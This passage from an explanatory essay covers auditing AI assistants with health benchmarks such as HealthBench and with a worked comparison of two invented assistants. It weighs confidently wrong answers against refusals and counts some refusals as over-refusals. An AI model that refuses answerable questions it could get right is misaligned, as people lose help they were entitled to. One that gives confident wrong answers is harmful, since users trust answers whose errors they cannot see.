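The Oxford findings suggest asking each question once plainly, once with a sentence expressing sadness, and once with a wrong belief attached. An assistant that passes only the plain version is not ready to advise people in trouble. Auditors can also state different confidence thresholds, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes, and compare accuracy and errors at each. As the threshold rises, a model that follows it should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right.

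Counting errors also treats serious and minor ones alike. Yuan and colleagues both counted unsafe responses and graded the harm in each. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Doctors could grade wrong medical answers in the same way.

### What health benchmarks add

Health has the best-developed public tests. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic conversations with grading criteria written by physicians (LLMReference, *HealthBench*). OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians in 60 countries (Inspect Evals, *HealthBench*). Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a response meets (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The score is the points earned divided by the points available. The conversations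 cover emergency referrals and cases where the assistant should ask for more context, and the criteria include accuracy and completeness.

This covers much of what an audit needs, but the overall score combines accuracy and completeness. Suppose a rubric gives ten points for each. A complete answer with a serious error might get six for accuracy and ten for completeness, while a careful answer with gaps might get the reverse, so both would score 80%. Anyone using the benchmark to set a default should look at the two scores separately.

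The score also isn't the chance that an answer is right. OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2% on the full benchmark, 46.2% on its hardest conversations and 95.7% on criteria that at least two physicians had validated. None of these figures could serve as p in the rule for answering. Long responses have an advantage because they meet more criteria by chance, so LLMReference tracks a length-adjusted score where it can.

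A successor, HealthBench Professional, tests assistants for clinicians. In about a third of its examples, physicians tried to make models fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also had specialists write their own responses to every task, with web access and no time limit. The table gives the scores reported in Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

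| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The same model scored 11 points higher in a product built for clinicians, which is a reason to test the product people will use as well as the model inside it. The scores look low partly because the test includes 3.5 times the usual share of the hardest conversations. OpenAI built the benchmark and has the top score on it, so results from other testers would be useful. A clinician can spot a doubtful claim that a patient would believe, so a high score doesn't show that the same default suits the public.

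### An audit of 1,000 questions

Suppose auditors put 1,000 answerable questions to two invented assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 950 | 800 |
| Right | 810 | 760 |
| Wrong | 140 | 40 |
| Declined | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy when answering | 85.3% | 95.0% |

A gives 50 more right answers than B and 100 more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one does harm c and declining is worth 0, A's total is 810 − 140c and B's is 760 − 40c. A is therefore better only if c is below 0.5, meaning that a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right one does good.

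That may hold for film trivia. For the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, c was 4 in the earlier examples, so A totals 250 and B totals 600. For the filing deadline, where c is 9, B totals 400 and A totals −450, so people would be better off with no assistant than with A.

B's lead grows if declining comes with a useful referral. If the referral is worth 0.2, A is better only when c is below 0.2. If it is worth more than a third of a right answer, B is better even when wrong answers do no harm.

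Real models can show a similar pattern. With the double check, Gemini 3 Pro gave ten fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so the check is worthwhile once a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right one does good. For GPT-5, the threshold was about a quarter as much harm.

The break-even point from an audit this size is less exact than it looks. If A and B give the same answer whenever both answer, and B declines everything that A does, they differ only on the 150 questions that A alone answered. The 95% confidence interval for the break-even point then runs from about 0.35 to 0.7, which is precise enough to choose B for medicine but not to settle a close case. Under the same assumptions, A's results show that 50 of B's 150 extra refusals were over-refusals and 100 prevented an error.

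Satisfaction scores would rank the wrong assistant higher. If users gave right answers, false answers and rare refusals with a reason the same ratings as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, A would average 3.57 out of 5 and B 3.37. B's average is a generous estimate, because people in that experiment liked refusals less when they were frequent. A third assistant that answered all 1,000 questions and got 517 of them wrong would match B's score.

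The scores would be the same whether the wrong answers were about film trivia or insulin, because people rate an answer before they see its consequences. All 200 people who get no answer from B know it, but many of the 140 who get a wrong answer from A think it was a good one.

Developers could collect a second rating after telling people whether the answer was right. If trust changed as it did in Warren and colleagues' experiment (down 1.42 points after a wrong answer, up 0.45 after a right one) and stayed the same for people who got no answer, average trust would rise by 0.17 points for A and 0.29 for B.
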